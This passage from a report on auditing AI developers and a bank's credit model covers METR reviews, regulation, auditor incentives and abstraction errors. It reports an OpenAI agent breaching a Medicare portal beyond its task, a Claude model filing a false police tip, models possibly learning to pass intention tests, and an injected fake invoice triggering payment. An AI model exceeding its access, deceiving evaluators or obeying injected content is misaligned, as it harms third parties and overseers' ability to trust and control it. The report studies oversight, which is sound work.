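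Redaction affected this exercise much more than the pilot. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and its agreement allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the most important parts of METR's reasoning.

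METR used the same access to check the section on automated research in the risk report Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A company can be right about the level of risk but wrong about whether it has reached a point at which its own policy calls for more caution, so an auditor needs to check both claims.

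An earlier review was harsher. In May, METR (2026) examined the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a survey of how people used the model had a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. To make this finding, METR only had to show that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, not that the risk was high.

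The terms can differ even between reviews of the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. A reader who learns that an outside evaluator "reviewed" a risk report still needs to know what the evaluator saw and who could stop publication.

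On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team deeper access, similar to that of its employees. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR's autumn work is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and access, but it covered one question at one company.

### What American laws and agreements require

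These exercises were voluntary. The main state law in the field is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify developers' claims. The object of verification is the developer's risk management, and the criteria come largely from the developer's own published framework. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but, as enacted, does not require them to hire an auditor.

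New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares the future auditors of frontier models to accounting firms. The auditors would investigate a developer's safety protocols and its compliance with the law.

Brundage and colleagues suggested in January that lawmakers could add compulsory audits to transparency laws of this kind. They noted that auditors would have few substantive standards to apply, because existing rules generally require companies only to have some sort of safety and security policy. An auditor could report that a developer had broken its policy, but would have little legal basis for saying the policy was too weak.

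A California bill would go further by placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). It is still a bill, so no company has to comply with it.

The federal FRONTIER Act is also only a proposal. Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

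On 29 September AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. It contained four commitments but no dates. In December the government's AI task force agreed deadlines with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

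The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. An auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no finished standard to audit against, but could help expose gaps in the drafts. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and readers would learn nothing about its safety until much later.

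The September pledge also leaves open what kind of work will be done, because Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent "auditors or evaluators". A firm that only tests whether a new model can write malware is an evaluator, but its report would not be an audit of the company as Brundage and colleagues use the term.

None of these measures applies to the bank, because it doesn't develop frontier AI. New York City requires bias audits of some automated tools, but only those used for employment decisions.

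### Are there enough standards and auditors?

Some people who support outside scrutiny think it is too early to talk of auditing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on tests of its intentions only because it learned in training how to pass them.

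Brundage and colleagues accept that no detailed set of audit criteria is widely accepted yet. They propose fixed goals for auditors and methods that change with the technology. In their view, rigid rules would encourage box-ticking and very loose ones would let companies shop for a lenient auditor. They would therefore create an independent body to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials if necessary, similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

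Auditors can also do useful work before the science is settled. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported and followed its own release policy. They can also find an argument inadequate, as METR's May review shows. METR has begun to standardise the questions too. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers produce evidence on their models' misbehaviour inside the company, on whether internal agents could get away with causing serious harm, and on how much AI is speeding up research.

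These replies work well for claims about procedure, but less well for an auditor's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low, which still depends heavily on expert judgement. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that others can test that judgement and develop standards from it. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators should examine it in private and publish their reasoning. Both positions are reasonable, but Anthropic's requires readers to trust the evaluator, and METR's autumn report shows how much trust that may involve.

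Auditors might also concentrate on the wrong harms. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company could truthfully advertise a clean audit of its defences against bioweapons while its chatbot gave dangerous advice to depressed teenagers. The four risk categories would help to prevent this only if auditors had to cover all four.

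The supply of auditors is a more practical problem. METR's autumn exercise took about 28 person-weeks, with two and a half people working for about eleven weeks. Repeating it at all six signatories of the accord would take more than three person-years and cover only one question about each company. Full audits would also need specialists in security, biology and corporate governance.

Many suitable experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members join if they disclosed their holdings. They also suggest that a lead firm could hire specialists for particular tasks, and that academics could train as auditors. Legal protection for honest work might persuade small firms to audit the riskiest systems, which they could otherwise avoid for fear of lawsuits.

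These measures would take time, and the authors warn that quality could fall if the industry grows too fast. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and would benefit from greater demand. That is a reason to want plenty of members from outside the industry on the body that oversees auditors, as they recommend, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### What an audit would add at the bank

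Brundage and colleagues wrote for frontier developers, but their method also applies to a bank with one scoring model, although their cost estimates don't. Suppose the bank and the pension fund agree on an independent auditor and on the claim to verify, which is that a loan officer reviewed every refusal in 2026 before the bank told the applicant.

The system that sends out refusal letters is a better starting point for the auditor than the lending department's log of reviews, because a refusal that nobody reviewed might not be in the log. Suppose the system sent 40,000 letters and the log contains 38,800 reviews. The auditor matches the two lists and finds that the 1,200 applicants missing from the log all came through a price comparison website. When the bank connected the website in May, its engineers set the software to send those refusals automatically, without the head of lending's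 knowledge.

The claim is false, even though the other three assessments could all have gone well. The model may predict defaults accurately, the bank may have protected both lists from tampering, and loan officers may be able to overrule the score. An ISO 42001 auditor who examined the reviews might have drawn a sample from the incomplete log. In any case, the fund would have seen only the certificate, which would not include a finding on the claim.

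The auditor would then look at the 38,800 reviews that did take place. If 9,000 of them lasted less than five seconds, the officers could hardly have read those applications. Whether those cases count as reviews depends on the criteria, so the bank and the fund should have agreed beforehand what a review requires, such as opening the applicant's file and recording a reason. In interviews, officers might attribute the short reviews to a target of 60 refusals an hour set by their managers.

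An auditor using the three lenses might also search the bank's servers and find that a branch in Spain still uses version 3 of the model, which the bank believes it retired. Release records might show that a junior engineer can switch off the review step without anyone's approval. The auditor could use the validators' report as evidence instead of repeating their calculations, after checking that it covers the versions the bank actually used.

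Immature standards are less of an obstacle here than at a frontier developer, because the bank's claim about refusals is specific and its records are fairly complete. Other claims would be much harder to audit. If the bank announced that its model "treats all applicants fairly", it could mean that men and women with the same finances get the same score, that the model refuses men and women equally often, or that it refuses creditworthy men and women equally often. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the auditor can't verify the claim until the bank specifies which one it means.

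## Who owns each assessment, who pays and who relies on it

The pension fund wants an audit of the bank's refusals, but the auditor would use the bank's records, and the bank might pay for the audit. The table compares that audit with the other three assessments. R marks what the law requires or, for ISO 27001, what the bank must do to get a certificate. T marks what is typical. The validation column has no R because SR 26-2 isn't binding. "Internal owner" means whoever at the bank is responsible for what is being assessed.

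| | Model validation | ISO 27001 audit | Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the scoring model work for its intended use, and what are its limits? | Does the bank manage information security as the standard requires? | Does the model meet the Act's requirements? | Did a loan officer review every refusal in 2026? |
| Object | Each version of the model (T) | The management system, within a written scope (R) | The model and the bank's quality management system (R) | Refusals, review records and staff practices (T) |
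| Criteria | The bank's policy and performance thresholds (T) | ISO 27001 (R) | The Act's rules for high-risk systems (R) | The claim that the bank and the fund agreed on (T) |
| Internal owner | Head of lending (T) | A named owner for each risk (R), chief information security officer for the system (T) | The bank as provider (R), through the head of lending (T) | Head of lending (T) |
| Assessor | The bank's validators (T) | An independent certification body (R) | The bank itself (R) | An independent auditor whom the fund accepts (T) |
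| Time covered | One version, followed by monitoring (T) | Three years, with at least yearly visits (R) | Before first use, followed by monitoring (R) | January to December 2026 (T) |
| Output | A report with limits on use (T) | A certificate for the stated scope (R) | A declaration of conformity, CE marking and database entry (R) | A finding on the claim (T) |
| Main user | The model risk committee (T) | Business partners (T) | The bank's financial supervisor (T) | The pension fund (T) |

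### Four roles behind the word "owner"

The "owner" of an assessment may mean whoever owns the risk, commissions the work, performs it or has to act on the findings. Suppose the auditor reports the 1,200 refusals that went out without a review. The head of lending owns the risk that such refusals harm applicants. The pension fund commissioned the audit and the auditor performed it. The bank's engineers have to change the software, and loan officers have to go back through the 1,200 applications.

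Confusing these roles can leave a problem unsolved. If the head of lending believes that the auditor is now responsible for fixing the problem, the software may keep refusing people automatically after the auditor's contract ends.

The roles are divided differently in the other assessments. In validation, the model risk committee asks for the review, the validators carry it out and the developers fix the model. For information security, the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* gives ownership to both executive and non-executive directors and calls for formal reports at least quarterly. The code is British and doesn't bind this bank, but it illustrates how a chief information security officer can run the system without being solely accountable for it. In the conformity assessment, the bank has all four roles. It can pay a consultant to write the technical file, but as the provider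 it remains legally responsible.

The payer may be yet another party. The bank pays the certification body, although its business partners rely on the certificate. The fund could pay for the audit of the refusals, which would remove the auditor's reason to please the bank. But the fund might prefer a harsh report, because it could use one to demand a lower price for the mortgages. Refused applicants may have more at stake than the bank or the fund, but they don't choose the auditor and may never see the report.

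### The three lines model

Many banks divide these roles using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) released the current version in July 2020 and explains it in its guide *The Three Lines Model*. First-line staff provide the organisation's products and services and manage the risks that come with them. Second-line staff supply expertise, monitoring and challenge on particular risks. Internal auditors, in the third line, give the board and management an independent view of how well this work is done.

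At the bank, the data scientists, loan officers and head of lending are in the first line, and the validators, compliance staff and security specialists are in the second. Bank regulators take a similar view. The definition of a bank's internal control system published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) includes functions for risk management, compliance and internal audit.

The IIA wants internal auditors to answer to the board, have unrestricted access to people and data, and plan their work without interference. It argues that nobody can be independent of management while doing management's job, and that second-line staff do that job when they set policies or risk limits.

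The bank's validators do work close to an auditor's when they report on the model's weaknesses, but they also sign off releases. Signing off a release is a management decision, and somebody else should check how they make it.

Internal audit can do that. Where a bank includes internal auditors in its model risk management, they evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies. The Federal Reserve expects that they generally won't repeat development or validation. An internal auditor at this bank might therefore ask whether the validators had enough time and data for effective challenge, but wouldn't usually recalculate the AUC of 0.76.

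This saves the bank from paying two teams for the same statistical work. But an auditor who knows little about statistics could mistake a tidy file for a rigorous review. The word "generally" allows the auditor to bring in a specialist and rerun a few of the validators' tests.

### What critics dislike about the lines

The IIA began reviewing the model, then called the three lines of defense, in January 2019 after years of complaints. Critics said "lines" suggested silos and a fixed sequence in which the second line waits for the first to finish. They also thought the diagram made the board look remote and the scheme was too rigid for small organisations. Some internal auditors felt restricted because colleagues could tell them a task wasn't third-line work.

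More than 2,000 practitioners commented on the revision. The IIA dropped the word "defense", described roles instead of structures, and allowed organisations to blend first- and second-line roles. Blending them makes sense for a ten-person lender, which can't afford a separate department for each.

FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, warns in its *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) that blending roles in split lines, which practitioners call "1.5" or "1B", can dilute or fragment responsibility. If this bank puts a small risk team inside the lending department, that team and the validators may each assume that the other checks the log of refusals. FMSB also notes that a poor culture undermines even well-designed policies.

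Internal auditors can report bad news to the board without going through the head of lending, but this helps only if the board wants to hear it. The IIA is not a neutral judge of how much internal audit matters, since it represents internal auditors and aims to make them indispensable to governance.

### Measure 8.1 of the EU code

The EU uses much the same division for companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose AI models. Measure 8.1 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits companies that sign the code to assign four responsibilities. A company fulfils the measure if it follows the arrangement in the third column, as appropriate for its risks. The bank doesn't provide such a model, so the last column is only a comparison.

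| Responsibility | Work involved | Who has it | Closest match at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Head of lending |
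| Risk support and monitoring | Helping with and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Head of internal audit |

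It makes sense for the head of research to own the model's risks because they can change or delay the model, which a risk manager often can't do. But they also want to launch it, so the code keeps the executive who supports and monitors risk management out of research and product development. Smaller companies get simpler rules and can, for example, give most of the oversight to a single board member.

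The division still leaves difficult questions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. The report interprets the measure by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose. It also considers proportionality, an EU law principle that matters here because a small developer can't staff four separate departments. It then compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist.

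Companies must describe the allocation in their Safety and Security Frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage these risks. The AI Office could then check, for instance, whether the person named as risk owner took part in the last decision to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) proposes similar criteria for grading such documents, including whether the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources and whether internal auditors take part in AI governance.

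Measure 8.2 covers staff, money, access to information and computing power because people need these resources to carry out their responsibilities. An internal auditor with no computing power, for example, couldn't rerun tests on a large model. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. One suggested sign is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

A company can meet all of this with its own employees. The code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate", so a developer and its critics could easily disagree about whether the developer needs it.

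### Insiders, outsiders and the fee

An internal auditor at the bank may already know that engineers connected a price comparison website in May, while an outside auditor may need a week to find out. Internal auditors can also watch a process all year and ask colleagues about unusual records. But the bank decides their promotions, which may compromise their independence.

Outside assessors don't depend on the bank for promotion and may have seen the same mistake at other banks, but if the bank chooses and pays them, they may want next year's contract. The AI Office's code defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control when reaching conclusions. The code doesn't set a percentage of income that counts as financial dependence. A firm that earns 2 percent of its income from one developer could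 plausibly pass, but one that earns 60 percent would have trouble. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about these questions.

Some of the bias may be unintentional. An auditor who has worked with a client for years may honestly find the client's explanations convincing. If the bias were all unintentional, changing who pays might not help much, so an experiment that changed who pays is useful evidence.

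### The trial in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and send the regulator a report. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements at the usual price.

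The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and randomly put about half in a treatment group. The rest kept hiring their own auditors. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was fixed at 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again for a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
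- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

If each reading has a 20 percent chance of being measured again, an auditor who falsifies many readings will probably have at least one of them checked. For an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten factories, the chance of at least one check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, assuming the checks were independent.

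Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also checked a sample of the factories that had hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported 93 percent of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had put 73 percent of the factories just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), while the engineers found only 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

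The treatment cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come just from firms that were already more honest joining the treatment group. This also suggests that incentives can reduce auditors' bias. But some false reporting continued, and treatment auditors still reported more factories as just under the particle limit than the engineers did.

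Factories in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The fall in average pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

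### How far the result transfers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. They also tested the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

Two features of the Gujarat trial matter for AI. Auditing there was very poor beforehand, so a market of reasonably careful auditors would gain less. The regulator also had real power, and in the year before the trial about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. An AI developer that receives an honest but critical audit under a voluntary scheme faces no comparable penalty.

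The biggest difference is what auditors measure. An engineer can return to a chimney and repeat a reading, and a second auditor could match the bank's refusal letters against the log and should find the same gaps. But if an auditor concludes that a frontier model poses a low risk of catastrophe, a second auditor may honestly disagree, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them was lenient. The trial is therefore good evidence about incentives for auditors of factual claims, but weaker evidence about audits that rest on judgement.

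Other research on fees has found something similar. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Boeing and Enron

Critics of self-assessment often cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, so staff paid by Boeing checked parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Congressional investigators later described an internal survey in which about four in ten of the responding Boeing employees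 with delegated duties reported undue pressure.

The case shows that delegation can fail badly, but not that outsiders would have caught the fault. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and people who mislead a regulator may well mislead an auditor. Manufacturers' employees had done such work for decades while flying became much safer. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary recommended that the FAA keep delegating. To judge delegation fairly, researchers would need to know how many faults insiders found, but the faults engineers fix rarely make the news.

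In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after correcting several years of overstated profits.

This looks like the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial measured, but one collapse can't establish how often large fees cause bad audits. Andersen's other clients paid it too, and most of them didn't collapse in scandal. Andersen also said that Enron had withheld information about one of the partnerships it used to keep debts off its accounts. The firm had a strong reason to be careful, since a scandal could destroy it, as this one did. Concern for its reputation evidently wasn't enough to prevent this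 failure, though it may have prevented others.

A bank that responds to the Boeing case by replacing its own validators with a consultancy it chooses and pays could end up with the same problem as Enron, whose auditor depended on it for fees. The consultants might also know less about the model than the validators did.

### Remedies

Assigning auditors stops a company from choosing a lenient one, but it requires someone trustworthy to make the assignments and enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer firms could examine a leading frontier AI developer. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, a milder measure that would stop companies from picking an auditor who offers easier conditions.

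Pooled fees break the link between an auditor's report and its payment. They do little unless someone other than the company assigns the auditor, because a company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Somebody also has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will skip work, as they seem to have done in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

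Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that arise from jobs rather than fees. An auditor who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and one who has just left a developer may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require a waiting period for moves in both directions. The Gujarat trial didn't test such a rule. In a field with few experts, a waiting period could exclude the people who best understand how a developer works.

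Rotation, which forces a company to change auditors every few years, is older and has a mixed record. Gujarat limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory, but false reports were still common. After Enron, three former heads of the American securities regulator supported compulsory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 instead restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. It also put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer that decides which firms may audit those companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

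Such an overseer can correct both careless and dishonest work, but only if it checks that work. Before the trial, Gujarat's regulator could already revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report. But it made little use of the reports because it thought them unreliable, and auditors had little reason to expect that anyone would repeat their measurements.

The bank and the fund could adopt much of this at modest cost. They could choose the auditor at random from a list of firms that both accept, split a fee fixed in advance, and have a second firm recheck one in five of the auditor's matches between refusal letters and reviews.

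## Why a technical evaluation report cannot show that risk is governed

A fixed fee and a randomly chosen assessor make an honest report more likely, but a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from one. Suppose the pension fund asks the bank how it controls the risks of its scoring model, and the bank sends its latest test results. Even if every figure is right, the results may not answer the fund's question.

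An organisation governs a risk if people with authority over the system know about the risk, decide what to do about it and make sure it happens. A risk can be low without being governed. For example, a bank can, by luck, use a good model for years while nobody monitors it.

### The missing premises

A technical evaluation report supports a narrow statement: a particular configuration, on particular tests at a particular time, behaved in a particular way. To conclude that the organisation governs the risk, a reader has to add several premises:

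- The system in use is the same as the one the testers examined.
- Assessors have also covered the organisation's other systems that could cause the same harm.
- Somebody will notice changes that could alter the results.
- Someone with the authority to stop or change the system used the results to make a decision.
- The organisation fixed the problems that the testers found.

Any of these can be false even if the tests were flawless. Testers can help establish some of them, for example by recording the exact version they examined or confirming a repair by retesting. But they rarely know whether the head of lending read their results or what the purchasing department plans to do next month.

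Readers can easily accept the five premises without noticing, because each is plausible on its own. If a reader gives each premise a 90 percent chance of being true, and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. They probably aren't independent, since a company that fixes problems promptly is also more likely to notice changes, so the real figure may be higher, up to 90 percent. But the reader based that 90 percent on general trust in the company, not on the test results.

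Readers of reports on frontier AI often have little other information. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that most covered only a single point in time. Assessors concentrated on models and paid much less attention to how companies managed risk. Companies also frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access they needed to reassess the risks.

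### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of an organisation, or a simplified version of it, as enough to judge the whole. They think auditors easily make such errors, often because they examine what is easiest to see instead of what is most dangerous. The paper describes four kinds.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. Besides its public product, a frontier developer may have previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) analyses the risks of one such system, Claude Mythos Preview, which in April was the company's most capable model. Anthropic staff used it heavily for coding and other work, but outside the company only certain customers had access. An evaluator who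 tested only the Claude models on general sale could have written an accurate report that missed Mythos Preview.

Configuration drift can make a result out of date even if nobody touches the model. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use, the databases it searches and the rules that determine which of several models answers. Suppose evaluators test a chatbot that can't search the web and find that it almost never reveals a private person's address. A month later, the company turns on web search for paying customers. The model is the same, but the evaluators' figure applies to a product those customers no longer use. The statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues propose would help auditors catch a swapped model, but the company would still have to show that the filters and tools hadn't changed.

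Connecting AI models that are each safe alone can also create an unsafe system. Suppose a company uses one model to summarise incoming emails and another to pay approved invoices, and both do well in separate tests. Engineers then connect them. A fraudster emails a fake invoice marked "approved", the summary repeats the word, and the second model pays it. Testing a model alone can also overstate a company's risk, because strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

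Anthropic's April report offers a small example of how easily a reader could mistake a test of one component for a test of the whole system. Three days after publication, the company amended the report to clarify that its red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

The fourth error is a mismatch between security boundaries. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but keep the model's weights in much less secure storage. Testers who attack only the public service can correctly report that it is secure, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and they suspect that many similar cases haven't been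 made public.

### A true report at a badly governed bank

The bank can make the same kind of mistake even though it has only one scoring model. Suppose its validators review the model in January and find it sound, with an AUC of 0.76 on recent loans, above the bank's minimum of 0.70. They recommend that the bank keep using the model, and the model risk committee agrees.

In April the purchasing department switches to a cheaper credit bureau. The old bureau listed a payment as missed after 30 days, but the new one waits until 60. Many applicants who have recently fallen behind now appear to pay on time, so their scores rise. The sign-off rule covers only new versions of the model, so nobody tells the validators.

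At the start of May the stability index reaches 0.28, and the bank's monitoring plan calls for an investigation above 0.25. An analyst emails the developers and the head of lending. The developers wait for the head of lending to decide whether to stop using the scores, while the head of lending assumes the developers are fixing a technical fault. The committee could settle this in one meeting, but nobody puts it on the agenda. By the start of September there is still no decision, and the bank, which lends 6 billion dollars a year, has lent about 2 billion since the alert.

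The January report might contain the sentences in the left-hand column below. All of them are still true in September.

| Sentence in the January report | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| The model ranked recent borrowers with an AUC of 0.76. | The payment histories now come from a bureau that counts missed payments differently. |
| The validators found no material errors in the payment histories they examined. | The validators have seen no data from the new bureau. |
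| The monitoring plan requires an investigation if the stability index exceeds 0.25. | The index reached 0.28 and nobody investigated. |
| The validators recommend that the bank continue to use the model. | The validators don't know about the new bureau or the alert. |

The validators did nothing wrong in January. If somebody had asked them in May, they could have found the problem by comparing the two bureaus' records for the same applicants and seeing that the definitions differed. The bank had enough technical skill, but its purchasing department had no duty to tell the validators about new data, and no particular person had to act on an alert. The fund couldn't discover either gap by checking the calculations in the January report.

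### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

Two incidents in 2026 show how much can depend on what people do after an AI system misbehaves. In June an OpenAI agent breached a government agency's data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency is Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

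| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
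| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company found it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after another incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. The evidence must therefore have been in OpenAI's records before anyone noticed it. The review covered billions of runs, too many for a person to read as they happened, so OpenAI would have needed an automatic way to flag this one to someone.

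Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, so almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious attacks, but not for novel incidents of this kind. It recommended that the government consider making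 companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. An evaluator could have measured perfectly how well it did that without learning how long OpenAI would take to notice a breach or whom it would tell. A test of whether the agent would break into a website would have been much more relevant, but it could not have shown either of these things.

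The second incident involved a smaller mistake and a similar delay. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. Nobody had forwarded the tip to the police, who then found it in the website's records, listed as spam.

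Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The outcome is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's controls, because in Philadelphia the website kept the tip from doing harm. If the tip had reached a detective in July, the same 81 days would have mattered much more.

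The incident also shows why test results published at a model's release can't cover everything. Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on a model's behaviour and risks, with each release. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, so its system card was nine months old when the model submitted the tip. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months and now aims to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often.

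Two incidents can't show how common such delays are. The public knows about both because the companies searched their records and disclosed what they found. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose and might seem safer to someone who only counted incidents.

### The case for trusting tests over records

Someone who distrusts paperwork could instead conclude from these incidents that the companies should have tested better for agents that work around restrictions. Better testing might have kept those agents off the live internet, and then nobody would have had to notify anyone. On this view, an assessor with limited time should spend it examining the system rather than the minutes of meetings about it.

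The argument for relying on technical tests is strong, because systems harm people through what they do, and tests measure what they do. A list of responsibilities or a signed approval is indirect evidence at best. A company could produce both in a week for a chatbot that tells people with chest pain to go for a run. An evaluator would discover the danger quickly by asking the chatbot about chest pain.

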